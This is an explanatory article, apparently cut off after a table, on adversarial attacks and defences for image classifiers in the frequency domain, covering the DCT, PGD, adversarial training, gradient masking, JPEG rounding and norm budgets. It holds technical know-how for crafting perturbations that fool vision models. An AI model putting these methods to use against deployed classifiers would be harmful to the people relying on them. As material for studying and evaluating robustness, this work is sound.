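# Adversarial attacks and defences in the frequency domain of images

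## Images as sums of waves and the adversarial perturbation

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the picture that causes the classifier to return a wrong label, although a person still sees the same scene. Most work on these attacks treats a picture as a grid of pixels, called the spatial domain. A smaller literature treats it as a sum of waves, some broad and others fine, and changes or inspects the amount of each wave. The list of these amounts is called the frequency domain. A computer can convert between the two domains with no loss beyond rounding. An attacker can use the frequency domain to choose what kind of detail to disturb, and a defender can use it to filter out detail or look for traces of tampering.

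### From pixels to waves

Take a single row of N pixels with brightness values x(0), …, x(N − 1). The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns them into N frequency coefficients, each of which is the amount of one cosine wave in the row:

X(k) = c(k) · Σ x(n) · cos[π(2n + 1)k / 2N], summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Here c(0) = √(1/N), and c(k) = √(2/N) for every other k. The index k counts half-cycles across the row. The wave for k = 0 is flat, the wave for k = 1 falls once from crest to trough, and the wave for k = N − 1 changes sign at every pixel. The factors c(k) scale each wave to unit length, and the waves are orthogonal, so the transform is an orthonormal change of basis. It is therefore invertible and preserves lengths and angles.

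Suppose a row has four pixels with brightness 100, 110, 130 and 160 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The flat coefficient is half the sum of the pixels, ½ × 500 = 250. For k = 1 the wave takes the values 0.653, 0.271, −0.271 and −0.653. Multiplying each pixel by the matching wave value and adding the results gives 65.3 + 29.8 − 35.2 − 104.5 = −44.6. The same method gives the other two coefficients.

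| k | Wave at the four pixels | Coefficient | What it adds to the four pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 250 | 125, 125, 125, 125 |
| 1 | 0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653 | −44.6 | −29.1, −12.1, 12.1, 29.1 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 10 | 5, −5, −5, 5 |
| 3 | 0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271 | −3.2 | −0.9, 2.1, −2.1, 0.9 |

Adding up the last column pixel by pixel gives 100, 110, 130, 160. The row brightens fairly smoothly from left to right, so the flat wave and the slowest one account for 99.8% of the sum of squares. Changing one coefficient changes every pixel. For example, raising the k = 3 coefficient by 8 changes the pixels by 2.2, −5.2, 5.2 and −2.2. Raising only the first pixel by 8 likewise changes all four coefficients.

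*The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) derives an exact meaning for "slow" and "fast" from the second difference, which is twice a pixel's value minus the values of its two neighbours and measures how sharply the row bends at that pixel. Taking the second difference of any of these cosine waves returns the same wave multiplied by 2 − 2cos(πk/N). For four pixels, the multipliers are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41 from the slowest wave to the fastest, so higher-frequency waves bend more between neighbouring pixels.

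For a picture, the transform runs along the rows and then down the columns:

X(k₁, k₂) = c(k₁) c(k₂) · ΣΣ x(n₁, n₂) · cos[π(2n₁ + 1)k₁ / 2N] · cos[π(2n₂ + 1)k₂ / 2N]

Each coefficient now belongs to a pattern with k₁ half-cycles in one direction and k₂ in the other. Small indices give broad shading, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. Large indices give fine texture and noise, and the largest give something close to a checkerboard of single pixels. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, call a disturbance "high frequency" only relative to the spectrum of natural images.

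Three transforms recur in this literature, and they differ in how well they locate a pattern. The Fourier transform is usually applied to the whole image. Its waves are complex, so each coefficient has an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). It measures frequency very precisely, but each wave runs across the entire image. If someone in one corner wears a striped shirt, the stripes raise coefficients that describe the whole image, and their position is recorded only in how the phases of many waves line up. The Fourier transform also treats each row as if it repeated, so in the example above 160 would sit next to 100, and representing that jump takes high frequencies. The DCT avoids the jump by continuing the row as a mirror image, which puts 160 next to 160.

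The block DCT locates patterns more precisely than a transform of the whole image, but measures their frequency less precisely. JPEG, the common file format for photographs, cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, transforms each block into 64 coefficients and rounds them. A large coefficient indicates a pattern within one block, but only eight frequencies are available in each direction. The wavelet transform uses short ripples of varying width instead of waves that fill a block or an image. Narrow ripples capture fine detail and locate it closely, while wide ripples capture broad shading and locate it loosely.

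The meaning of "low frequency" depends on the transform. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) applies the DCT to whole images 224 pixels wide and found that its attack worked best in roughly the lowest eighth of the indices in each direction, which means fewer than 28 half-cycles across the image. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) divides images of the same size into 784 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and calls a coefficient low when its two indices add up to 3 or less. The slowest non-flat wave in a block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, which is equivalent to 28 half-cycles across the image. Every wave in the first paper's low band is therefore slower than any non-flat wave in the second paper's blocks.

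### The adversarial perturbation and its budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found this change by searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions. If a score is close to a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, an attacker can shift each pixel slightly in the direction of its weight, and together these small shifts change the score a lot.

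Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a second image z as adversarial if the classifier gives z its highest score for a different label, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The difference z − x is the adversarial perturbation, and ε is the attacker's budget. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

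Researchers usually measure the distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising four pixels by 4 each gives an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of 8. Raising only one pixel, by 8, gives 8 on both. An ℓ2 budget of 8 allows either change, but an ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows only the first. In one of their ℓ∞ experiments, Croce and Hein set ε to 0.031, or about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice, and neither accounts for whether the change falls on a plain wall or on gravel.

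Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. According to Guo and colleagues, a white-box attack on a standard classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can take as few as ten gradient computations, while a black-box attack on the same kind of model takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries.

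A transfer attack avoids most of those queries because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) extends the definition of transferability to include models with different architectures.

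### Computing an attack, and training against it

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on image x with correct label y. The attacker wants to make L as large as the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a fast method that takes one step, moving every pixel by ε up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

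x(t + 1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection clips each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that receives the same sign every time moves by 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then stays where it is. For an ℓ2 budget the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer.

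PGD raises the loss step by step from its starting point, so it might miss a perturbation elsewhere in the allowed set that gives a much higher loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were similar. From these experiments, they conjectured, without proof, that no attack relying on gradients alone was likely to do much better.

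The same paper turns the attack into a training method. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of perturbations within the budget and E is the average over the training data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images as learning proceeds and updates the network on the perturbed copies. The resulting protection covers the set S that the trainer chose. Nothing in the formula covers a perturbation outside it.

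Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The figure means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tested and 64% against transfer attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies.

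Robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. Croce and Hein show how far off it can be with a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so extreme that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero at almost every pixel, leaving PGD almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again, even though this doesn't change any of the model's decisions. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the useful gradients without removing the weakness.

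Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning by the user. It contains two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses only queries and so does not depend on the quality of the gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack brought robust accuracy below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test. A defence with an unusual design still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is built for that design.

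### Three meanings of "frequency-domain"

All of these definitions refer to pixels. Papers that adapt them to the frequency domain may move any of three things there, and some move more than one.

An attacker may search over frequency coefficients instead of pixel values. Guo and colleagues vary only 2,352 low-frequency coefficients of a colour image that has 150,528 pixel values, convert the result back to pixels and submit it to an ordinary classifier. White-box methods need little change to work on coefficients, because the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the DCT of the gradient with respect to the pixels. The size of the perturbation is still measured as the distance between the original image and the altered one.

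The budget can also apply to frequency coefficients. Deng and Karam give each of the 64 coefficients in a block its own limit, based on the smallest change that a person can notice at that frequency. On the 0 to 255 scale, these limits range from 6.32 to 68.78, while the pixel attack they compare against limits every pixel to a change of 10. Each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't. Changing the highest-frequency coefficient by its full 68.78 changes some pixels by more than 16, which exceeds the pixel limit. Brightening a whole block by 10 stays within the pixel limit but changes the zero-frequency coefficient by 80, which exceeds its limit of 34.61.

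A JPEG file stores rounded DCT coefficients, which a classifier can take as input without converting them to pixels. An attacker might control these coefficients directly, or might control only a photograph that someone else will later compress. A budget of "ε = 8" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies whether it limits changes to pixel values or to coefficients.

Confusing these three things causes many of the contradictory claims on the subject. Yin and colleagues make a related point: the spectrum of an adversarial perturbation depends on how the attacker builds it, and overlooking this has led to many false claims of being able to detect attacks. For example, studies differ on which frequencies are the most dangerous. Guo and colleagues found that random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length fooled a classifier most often when confined to low frequencies, while Deng and Karam found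 middle frequencies the most effective by a wide margin. But Deng and Karam's limits vary from one coefficient to the next, and their middle band holds 44 of the 64 coefficients, against 10 each for the low and high bands, so their attack had far more room in the middle. Both results can be right, because the two studies rank frequencies under different budgets and define low frequencies differently.

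## Whether a change of basis changes what an attacker can do

Rewriting a vulnerable pixel classifier to take DCT coefficients as input does not by itself protect it. Every perturbation that fooled the original classifier also fools the new one, and an attacker who knows the model can find it just as easily. The proof has three short steps, each with an assumption that real systems can violate. The ℓ∞ budget needs separate treatment.

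### The argument for a fixed classifier

If x is the list of an image's d pixel values and D is the d × d DCT matrix, whose rows are the waves, then Dx is the list of coefficients. For a colour image, the transform runs on each channel separately, and d is the number of pixels in one channel.

The transform D is linear and invertible. If the attacker adds δ to the pixels of an image x, the coefficients become D(x + δ) = Dx + Dδ, so they change by Dδ whatever the image. *Feature Distillation* (2018), a paper on a JPEG-based defence, uses this identity for 8×8 blocks. Conversely, changing the coefficients by Δ changes the pixels by D⁻¹Δ. The same holds for the Fourier transform, which *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018) also treats as a change of basis.

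Placing the transform D in front of a model g that takes coefficients as input gives a model that takes pixels, f(x) = g(Dx). Both give the same answer for the same picture, so δ fools f exactly when Dδ fools g. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is Dᵀ times the gradient with respect to the coefficients, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses this to attack ResNet-50, a common image network, by putting a DCT layer and an inverse DCT layer in front of it. The two layers cancel, so the network's output on an unperturbed image stays the same, but an attacker can compute gradients and add a perturbation between them.

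The last step concerns size. The waves have unit length and are orthogonal, so DᵀD is the identity matrix, and

‖Dδ‖₂² = δᵀDᵀDδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂²

An orthonormal transform preserves the sum of squares, for images as well as perturbations. This is known as Parseval's identity. In the earlier row of four pixels, the squares of 100, 110, 130 and 160 add up to 64,600, and so do the squares of the four unrounded coefficients.

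Whether the Fourier transform preserves a perturbation's length depends on how the transform is scaled. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) defines the transform of N values with a factor of 1/√N, which preserves length. Some software omits that factor from the forward transform, which makes every coefficient √N times larger. The same numerical budget applied to those coefficients therefore allows a perturbation √N times smaller than under the length-preserving version.

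With correct scaling, an attacker who has an ℓ2 budget has the same choices in either basis, and two PGD runs, one in each basis, that start from the same image visit the same images at every step. Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. A normalised ℓ2 step in pixels is α∇/‖∇‖₂. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is D∇, which has the same length, so the step in coefficients is αD∇/‖∇‖₂, which converts back to α∇/‖∇‖₂ in pixels. The projection also shrinks the perturbation by the same factor in both bases.

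Random search behaves the same way, as long as it uses every coefficient. Guo and colleagues note that drawing noise of fixed ℓ2 length across all the DCT coefficients is identical to drawing it across all the pixels. Their low-frequency noise was therefore more successful because it left most of the coefficients unchanged, which an attacker can also do against a classifier that reads pixels.

### Why an ℓ∞ budget changes with the basis

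An ℓ2 budget allows every perturbation inside a sphere, so rotating the basis doesn't change which perturbations are allowed. An ℓ∞ budget allows every perturbation inside a cube. Limiting each pixel to ε gives a cube aligned with the pixel axes, while limiting each frequency coefficient to ε gives a cube of the same size aligned with the frequency axes. Each cube has corners outside the other, so each budget allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

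Parseval's identity limits how far they stick out. In any list of d numbers, the largest absolute value is at most the Euclidean length. The length, in turn, is at most √d times the largest absolute value, because it is the root of d squares, none larger than the largest one. Together these give

‖Dδ‖∞ ≤ ‖Dδ‖₂ = ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The same reasoning with δ and Dδ exchanged gives ‖δ‖∞ ≤ √d · ‖Dδ‖∞, so the ℓ∞ norms of δ and Dδ differ by at most a factor of √d.

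An 8×8 block has 64 pixels, so the factor is 8. An attacker can reach the bound by adding ε to every pixel. The flat wave has the value 1/8 at each pixel, so the constant coefficient changes by 64 × ε/8 = 8ε. Every other wave sums to zero over the block, so the other 63 coefficients don't change.

Now suppose the attacker changes all 64 coefficients by ε, choosing the signs so that every wave pushes the top-left pixel in the same direction. The change at that pixel is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the 64 waves there. Each two-dimensional wave is the product of two one-dimensional ones, so the sum is the square of

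√(1/8) + ½ · [cos(π/16) + cos(2π/16) + … + cos(7π/16)] = 0.3536 + 2.2883 = 2.6418

which is about 6.98. The attacker could pick any other pixel and get the same total, because the cosines there have the same absolute values in a different order. With ε = 8, the chosen pixel moves by about 56 grey levels. It takes about 76% of the perturbation's squared length, and the other 63 pixels share the rest.

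The gap grows with the area the transform covers. For a DCT of a whole 224×224 image, √d is 224, so brightening every pixel by one grey level moves the constant coefficient by 224. These are worst cases. If an attacker shifted each pixel up or down by ε at random, a typical coefficient would change by only about ε. Still, the gap appears in practice. On CIFAR-10, where researchers generally accept pixel changes of up to 0.03 as invisible, Awasthi and colleagues ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget on the DCT coefficients. The resulting images looked unchanged, but some pixels had changed by far more than 0.03. This helps explain why adversarial training against one cube can leave a network vulnerable to attacks within the other.

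The best step differs too. PGD follows the gradient for an ℓ2 budget and the signs of its entries for an ℓ∞ budget because each is the steepest step for its norm, as Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. Taking signs and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then taking signs. For example, an image of two pixels has the waves (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the loss has gradient (3, 1) with respect to the pixels, its gradient with respect to the coefficients is (2.83, 1.41).

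| Step | Change to the two pixels | Change to the two coefficients | Rise in the loss, to first order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 step of length 1.41, in either basis | 1.34, 0.45 | 1.26, 0.63 | 4.47 |
| ℓ∞ step in pixels, ε = 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 4.00 |
| ℓ∞ step in coefficients, ε = 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 1 | 4.24 |

All three steps have the same Euclidean length. The pixel attack brightens both pixels equally, while the coefficient attack changes only the first one. In general, the rise under an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so at equal ε the attacker does better in the basis where the gradient is more spread out. A gradient concentrated on a few isolated pixels spreads over many frequencies, which makes a budget on coefficients more dangerous than one on pixels, and the reverse is true when the gradient is concentrated on a few frequencies.

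Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so they have no sign. Faghri and colleagues replace the sign step with one that keeps the phase of each gradient coefficient and sets every amplitude to ε. At ε = 20/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of all the leading CIFAR-10 defences they tested to almost zero. That is two and a half times the usual pixel budget of 8/255, so part of the damage comes from the larger budget and not from the change of basis.

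Taking the signs of pixel changes also moves energy between frequencies. In a row of four pixels, the slowest non-flat wave has the signs (1, 1, −1, −1). The DCT of those signs has a coefficient of 1.85 for the original wave and −0.77 for the fastest one, which therefore holds 15% of the energy. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found this leak in their own attack, which filters the gradient to a chosen band and then takes the signs of the pixel changes. Their ℓ2 perturbations stay within the band, but their ℓ∞ perturbations don't.

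The factor of √d appears again when converting a guarantee from one norm to another. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) explains that a classifier that withstands every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε also withstands every perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to ε/√d. Since ℓ2 length is the same in both bases, the ε/√d radius holds for both pixels and coefficients.

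### Training can find a different classifier

So far, g has been an existing classifier rewritten to take coefficients. In practice, engineers usually train a new network on coefficients, and it may learn a different function than a network trained on pixels would.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, worked out when the basis matters. In their simplest case, linear regression by gradient descent, rotating all the data and the starting weights rotates every update in the same way, so the final model makes the same predictions. The argument extends to a fully connected network because each unit in the first layer starts by taking a weighted sum of all the inputs. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation, so a fully connected network trained from them by ordinary stochastic gradient descent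 has the same chance of learning any given function whether it reads pixels or DCT coefficients.

Most image classifiers don't meet those conditions. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular training algorithms, adjust the step size for each weight separately, so their results depend on the axes. A convolutional network depends on them even more, because it applies the same small filter across the whole input. This suits pixels, since an edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture, but neighbouring frequency coefficients describe different waves. Li and colleagues also constructed a task on which any method unaffected by rotation needs at least on the order of d² training examples, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number. Their theorem is about how much data a network needs, not how robust it is.

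Faghri and colleagues directly connect the choice of network to robustness, but only for linear models. A fully connected linear network and a two-layer linear convolutional network both compute a weighted sum of the pixels, so they can represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent leads them to different ones. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, then under some technical conditions the fully connected network approaches the classifier that withstands the largest possible ℓ2 perturbation. The convolutional network approaches the one that withstands the largest possible perturbation as measured by the ℓ∞ norm of its Fourier coefficients. The training algorithm also matters. Gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradient gives the greatest robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes. If the algorithm is applied to coefficients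 instead of pixels, the same theorem gives robustness to ℓ1 changes in the coefficients, and generally a different classifier.

A network trained on coefficients can therefore be either more robust or less robust than one trained on pixels. Once training ends, though, it is a fixed function g, and the three steps still apply to g(Dx), so taking coefficients as input does not in itself protect it. A fair comparison requires attacking both networks under the same budget, measured in the same basis, and passing gradients through the transform.

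### Rounding breaks the first two steps

JPEG does more than change the basis. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against deepfake generators, describes the stages of JPEG encoding. The encoder first converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour channels, subtracts 128, and applies the block DCT. Gradients pass through all of these operations. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, and this quantisation can't be undone.

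Suppose a coefficient is 35 and its quantization step is 16. The encoder divides 35 by 16, rounds the result to 2 and stores it, and the decoder reads that back as 32. If an attacker raises the coefficient by 4, to 39, the encoder still stores 2 and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker raises it by 6, to 41, the encoder stores 3, which the decoder reads back as 48, so the decoded value rises by 16.

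Once the coefficients are rounded, different images can produce the same stored values, so the map is no longer invertible. Rounding is flat except where the stored value jumps, so an attacker who differentiates through it gets a zero gradient almost everywhere. This is gradient masking if the classifier still makes mistakes on images a few rounding steps away. Rounding removes perturbations that stay within one step but leaves those that cross a boundary, and the attacker can look for these by treating the rounding as smooth. The remaining protection depends on the step size and on how small a perturbation can fool the classifier.

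### Pixels must be valid

An image file usually holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, a restriction the three steps left out. It applies to the image whichever basis the classifier uses, but it can undo an attack computed in coefficients.

Raising the constant coefficient of a block by 3 raises every pixel by 0.375, so if the original pixels are whole numbers, rounding restores them all. Raising a single pixel by 3 is a change of the same ℓ2 length, but it survives rounding. Since no wave in an 8×8 block exceeds about 0.24 at any pixel, rounding erases any change of less than about 2 to a single coefficient.

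Researchers disagree about how much rounding weakens an attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says that rounding slightly degrades an attack, while *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) says that it almost always destroys one. They differ mainly because they consider perturbations of different sizes. The first paper reports that rounding rarely affects a one-step attack that moves each pixel by 10% of its range, but cannot be ignored for smaller perturbations. Bonnet and colleagues consider strong attacks that cause very little distortion. They calculate that for a randomly oriented perturbation of an ImageNet picture, rounding shrinks the total change once the mean squared change per pixel value falls below 0.08, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 of a grey level. Rounding erases a one-step sign attack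 if ε is below half a grey level, but increases it to a full level if ε is between a half and one.

Evaluations often miss this effect. Bonnet and colleagues found that 22 of 25 papers on adversarial attacks at two major vision conferences in 2019 produced arrays of real numbers instead of digital images. An attacker can feed such numbers to a private copy of the model, but has to send the real target a file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), which analyses 35 attack methods, calls this mismatch between real-valued and whole-number images the discretisation problem.

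Attackers can repair much of the damage caused by rounding pixel values to whole numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* searches nearby whole-number images for one that still works. Bonnet and colleagues use the model's gradient to choose whether to round each pixel up or down, as does *DMS* (2024). Whole-number storage therefore defeats very small perturbations and attacks that ignore rounding, but attackers can plan for it.

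Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so an attack that aims at one frequency in a bright or dark area also disturbs others. For example, adding 10 to the k = 2 coefficient of four white pixels at 255 would change them by 5, −5, −5 and 5. The first and last pixels can't go any higher, so clipping leaves changes of 0, −5, −5 and 0. The k = 2 coefficient then changes by only 5, and the flat one changes by −5. Awasthi and colleagues clip in this way after converting their perturbed coefficients back to pixels, so the image that reaches the network may not have the coefficients that the attack chose.

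### An attacker who writes the compressed file

When an attacker supplies pixels and someone else compresses them as a JPEG, rounding may erase the perturbation. An attacker who writes the JPEG file chooses the rounded coefficients it stores, so the perturbation reaches the decoder intact. In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) produce these coefficients directly, using gradients in the DCT domain to guide the rounding. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) also perturbs the coefficients and sets a separate limit for each colour channel and frequency.

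The smallest possible change is now one quantisation step. If a coefficient has a step of 16, a budget of 8 allows no change to it when the attacker starts from an existing file. Other formats have even coarser steps. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) concerns files that store each block as an index into a codebook of typical blocks. Changing one index replaces a whole block of pixels, so a tiny change in the file can be large and visible in the picture.

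Whether the attacker gains any new inputs depends on what the classifier reads. If a decoder first turns the file into pixels, the classifier receives an ordinary image, and the attacker could have sent the same pixels in a lossless format if the system accepts one. If the classifier reads the coefficients directly, the attacker can send coefficients that no valid image would produce, unless the system checks for them. For example, when a block's constant coefficient is at its maximum, every pixel is white, so adding 40 to another coefficient would push some pixels above the limit of 255. A decoder would clip those pixels, but a classifier that reads coefficients receives the full 40.

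### Transforms that do not preserve length

JPEG's colour conversion is invertible but not orthonormal. Adding ε to a pixel's red, green and blue values adds ε to its brightness channel and leaves the other two channels unchanged, so the ℓ2 length of the change falls from 1.73ε to ε. The same ℓ2 budget therefore allows different changes in JPEG's colour channels than in red, green and blue, even before the DCT.

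Other transforms produce more coefficients than there are pixels. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) base the attack in *Frame the adversary* on one of these, the Gabor frame, which describes an image with overlapping wave patterns that each cover a limited area. Because the patterns overlap, the coefficients are not independent of each other.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a transform gives three coefficients, a, b and 0.71(a + b). Raising both pixels by 1 changes the coefficients by 1, 1 and 1.41, which has length 2. Raising one pixel by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes them by 1, −1 and 0, which has length 1.41. The two pixel changes have the same length, so Parseval's identity fails. The first step of the argument now works in only one direction, because every pixel change gives a set of coefficient changes but most sets of coefficient changes match no image. If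 an attacker raises only the third coefficient by 1, the closest match raises each pixel by 0.35, which changes the coefficients by 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5 rather than 0, 0 and 1.

Kouni and colleagues therefore admit only coefficient changes that some pixel change produces, and prove that a fixed factor converts a budget in each domain to one in the other. A pixel perturbation of size ε becomes a coefficient perturbation of size at most Aε, where A is the most that the transform can stretch any perturbation. The corresponding factor for the inverse transform is B. In the two-pixel example, A is 1.41 and B is 1. An attacker still can't produce any image that they couldn't produce by changing pixels directly. But an ℓ2 budget on the coefficients is an ellipsoid in pixel space instead of a sphere, so it allows larger changes in some directions than in others, and the steepest step within it no longer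 follows the pixel gradient.

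## Which frequencies image classifiers depend on

Many papers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. This description combines three separate claims. The first is that an attacker who can use every frequency puts most of the perturbation's energy into fine detail. The second is that a classifier's output responds more to fine detail than to broad shading. The third is that attacks succeed at high frequencies and fail when restricted to low ones. A defence that filters out fine detail depends on the third claim, which has the weakest support.

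An attack's perturbation can be mostly high-frequency even when a purely low-frequency attack would also succeed. Suppose the gradient of the loss is 3 for one slow wave, 4 for one fast wave and zero for all the others. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to 1, the best step changes the slow coefficient by 0.6 and the fast one by 0.8, which raises the loss by 5 to first order. The fast wave holds 64% of this perturbation's energy. Under the same limit, changing only the slow wave raises the loss by 3, and changing only the fast wave raises it by 4. If a rise of 2.5 is enough to change the label, either change alone succeeds.

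By the same arithmetic, if a band of frequencies holds a share p of the gradient's squared length, an ℓ2 attack confined to that band achieves √p of the full rise, to first order. A band with only a tenth of the squared length still gives about 32% of the rise, and an attacker can make up the difference with roughly three times the budget.

### Three instruments

Yin and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate. For each position in the Fourier spectrum, they build a wave of unit ℓ2 length from the coefficient at that position and its mirror image, which are both needed to make the wave real-valued. They multiply the wave by a fixed strength and add it to each colour channel with a random sign. They then plot the error rate for every wave in what they call a Fourier heat map, with the lowest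 frequencies at the centre.

The waves do not depend on the model, so a heat map shows how a network responds to a typical disturbance at each frequency, not the worst one. The waves are also stronger than typical pixel attacks, which change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used waves with an L2 norm of 4 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is a root-mean-square change of about 32 grey levels over a 32×32 channel. On ImageNet they used a norm of 15.7, or about 18 grey levels. A heat map can rank frequencies, but the ranking may not hold for much smaller changes.

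Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use the gradient instead, so they don't need to choose a strength. As with the DCT, transforming the pixel gradient gives the gradient for every frequency at once. They square the amplitude of each coefficient and add up the squares in rings around the zero frequency. They then divide each ring's sum by the total, excluding the zero frequency, and average over 1,000 validation images to get the share of the network's sensitivity in each ring.

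This measure gives only each ring's share of the gradient, so a fragile network and a robust one can have the same profile. Outer rings also contain more coefficients than inner ones, about twice as many at radius 10 as at radius 5, so a gradient spread evenly over all the coefficients would appear to favour high frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues' band-limited PGD, called DCT-PGD, directly tests the claim about confinement. At each step, it computes the pixel gradient, takes its DCT, sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero and converts the rest back to pixels before updating the image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack is only approximately confined to the band because of the leak described earlier.

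### The early case for high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued that people label pictures by their low frequencies, while a network trained to reduce its loss will use anything that predicts the label. Their best-known evidence is a set of eight test images from CIFAR-10. They split each image into a low-frequency part, within radius 12 of the centre of the spectrum, and a high-frequency part. The low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly, but mislabelled the low-frequency part.

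They derived a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from such cases. If removing the high frequencies changes the network's answer but not a person's, the filtered image is itself an adversarial example for any budget larger than its distance from the original. The network then can't be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is valid, but that distance may be well above the budgets attackers normally use. The eight selected images show that the effect exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

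Yin and colleagues found stronger evidence that high frequencies carry useful information. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. The networks reached 50% accuracy on images with only high frequencies left, which were nearly invisible. They exceeded 30% on images with only the lowest frequencies left, which looked like blobs of colour.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested them on ordinary images.

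| Radius of the split | Share of coefficients in the low part | Test accuracy, trained on the low part | Test accuracy, trained on the high part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |

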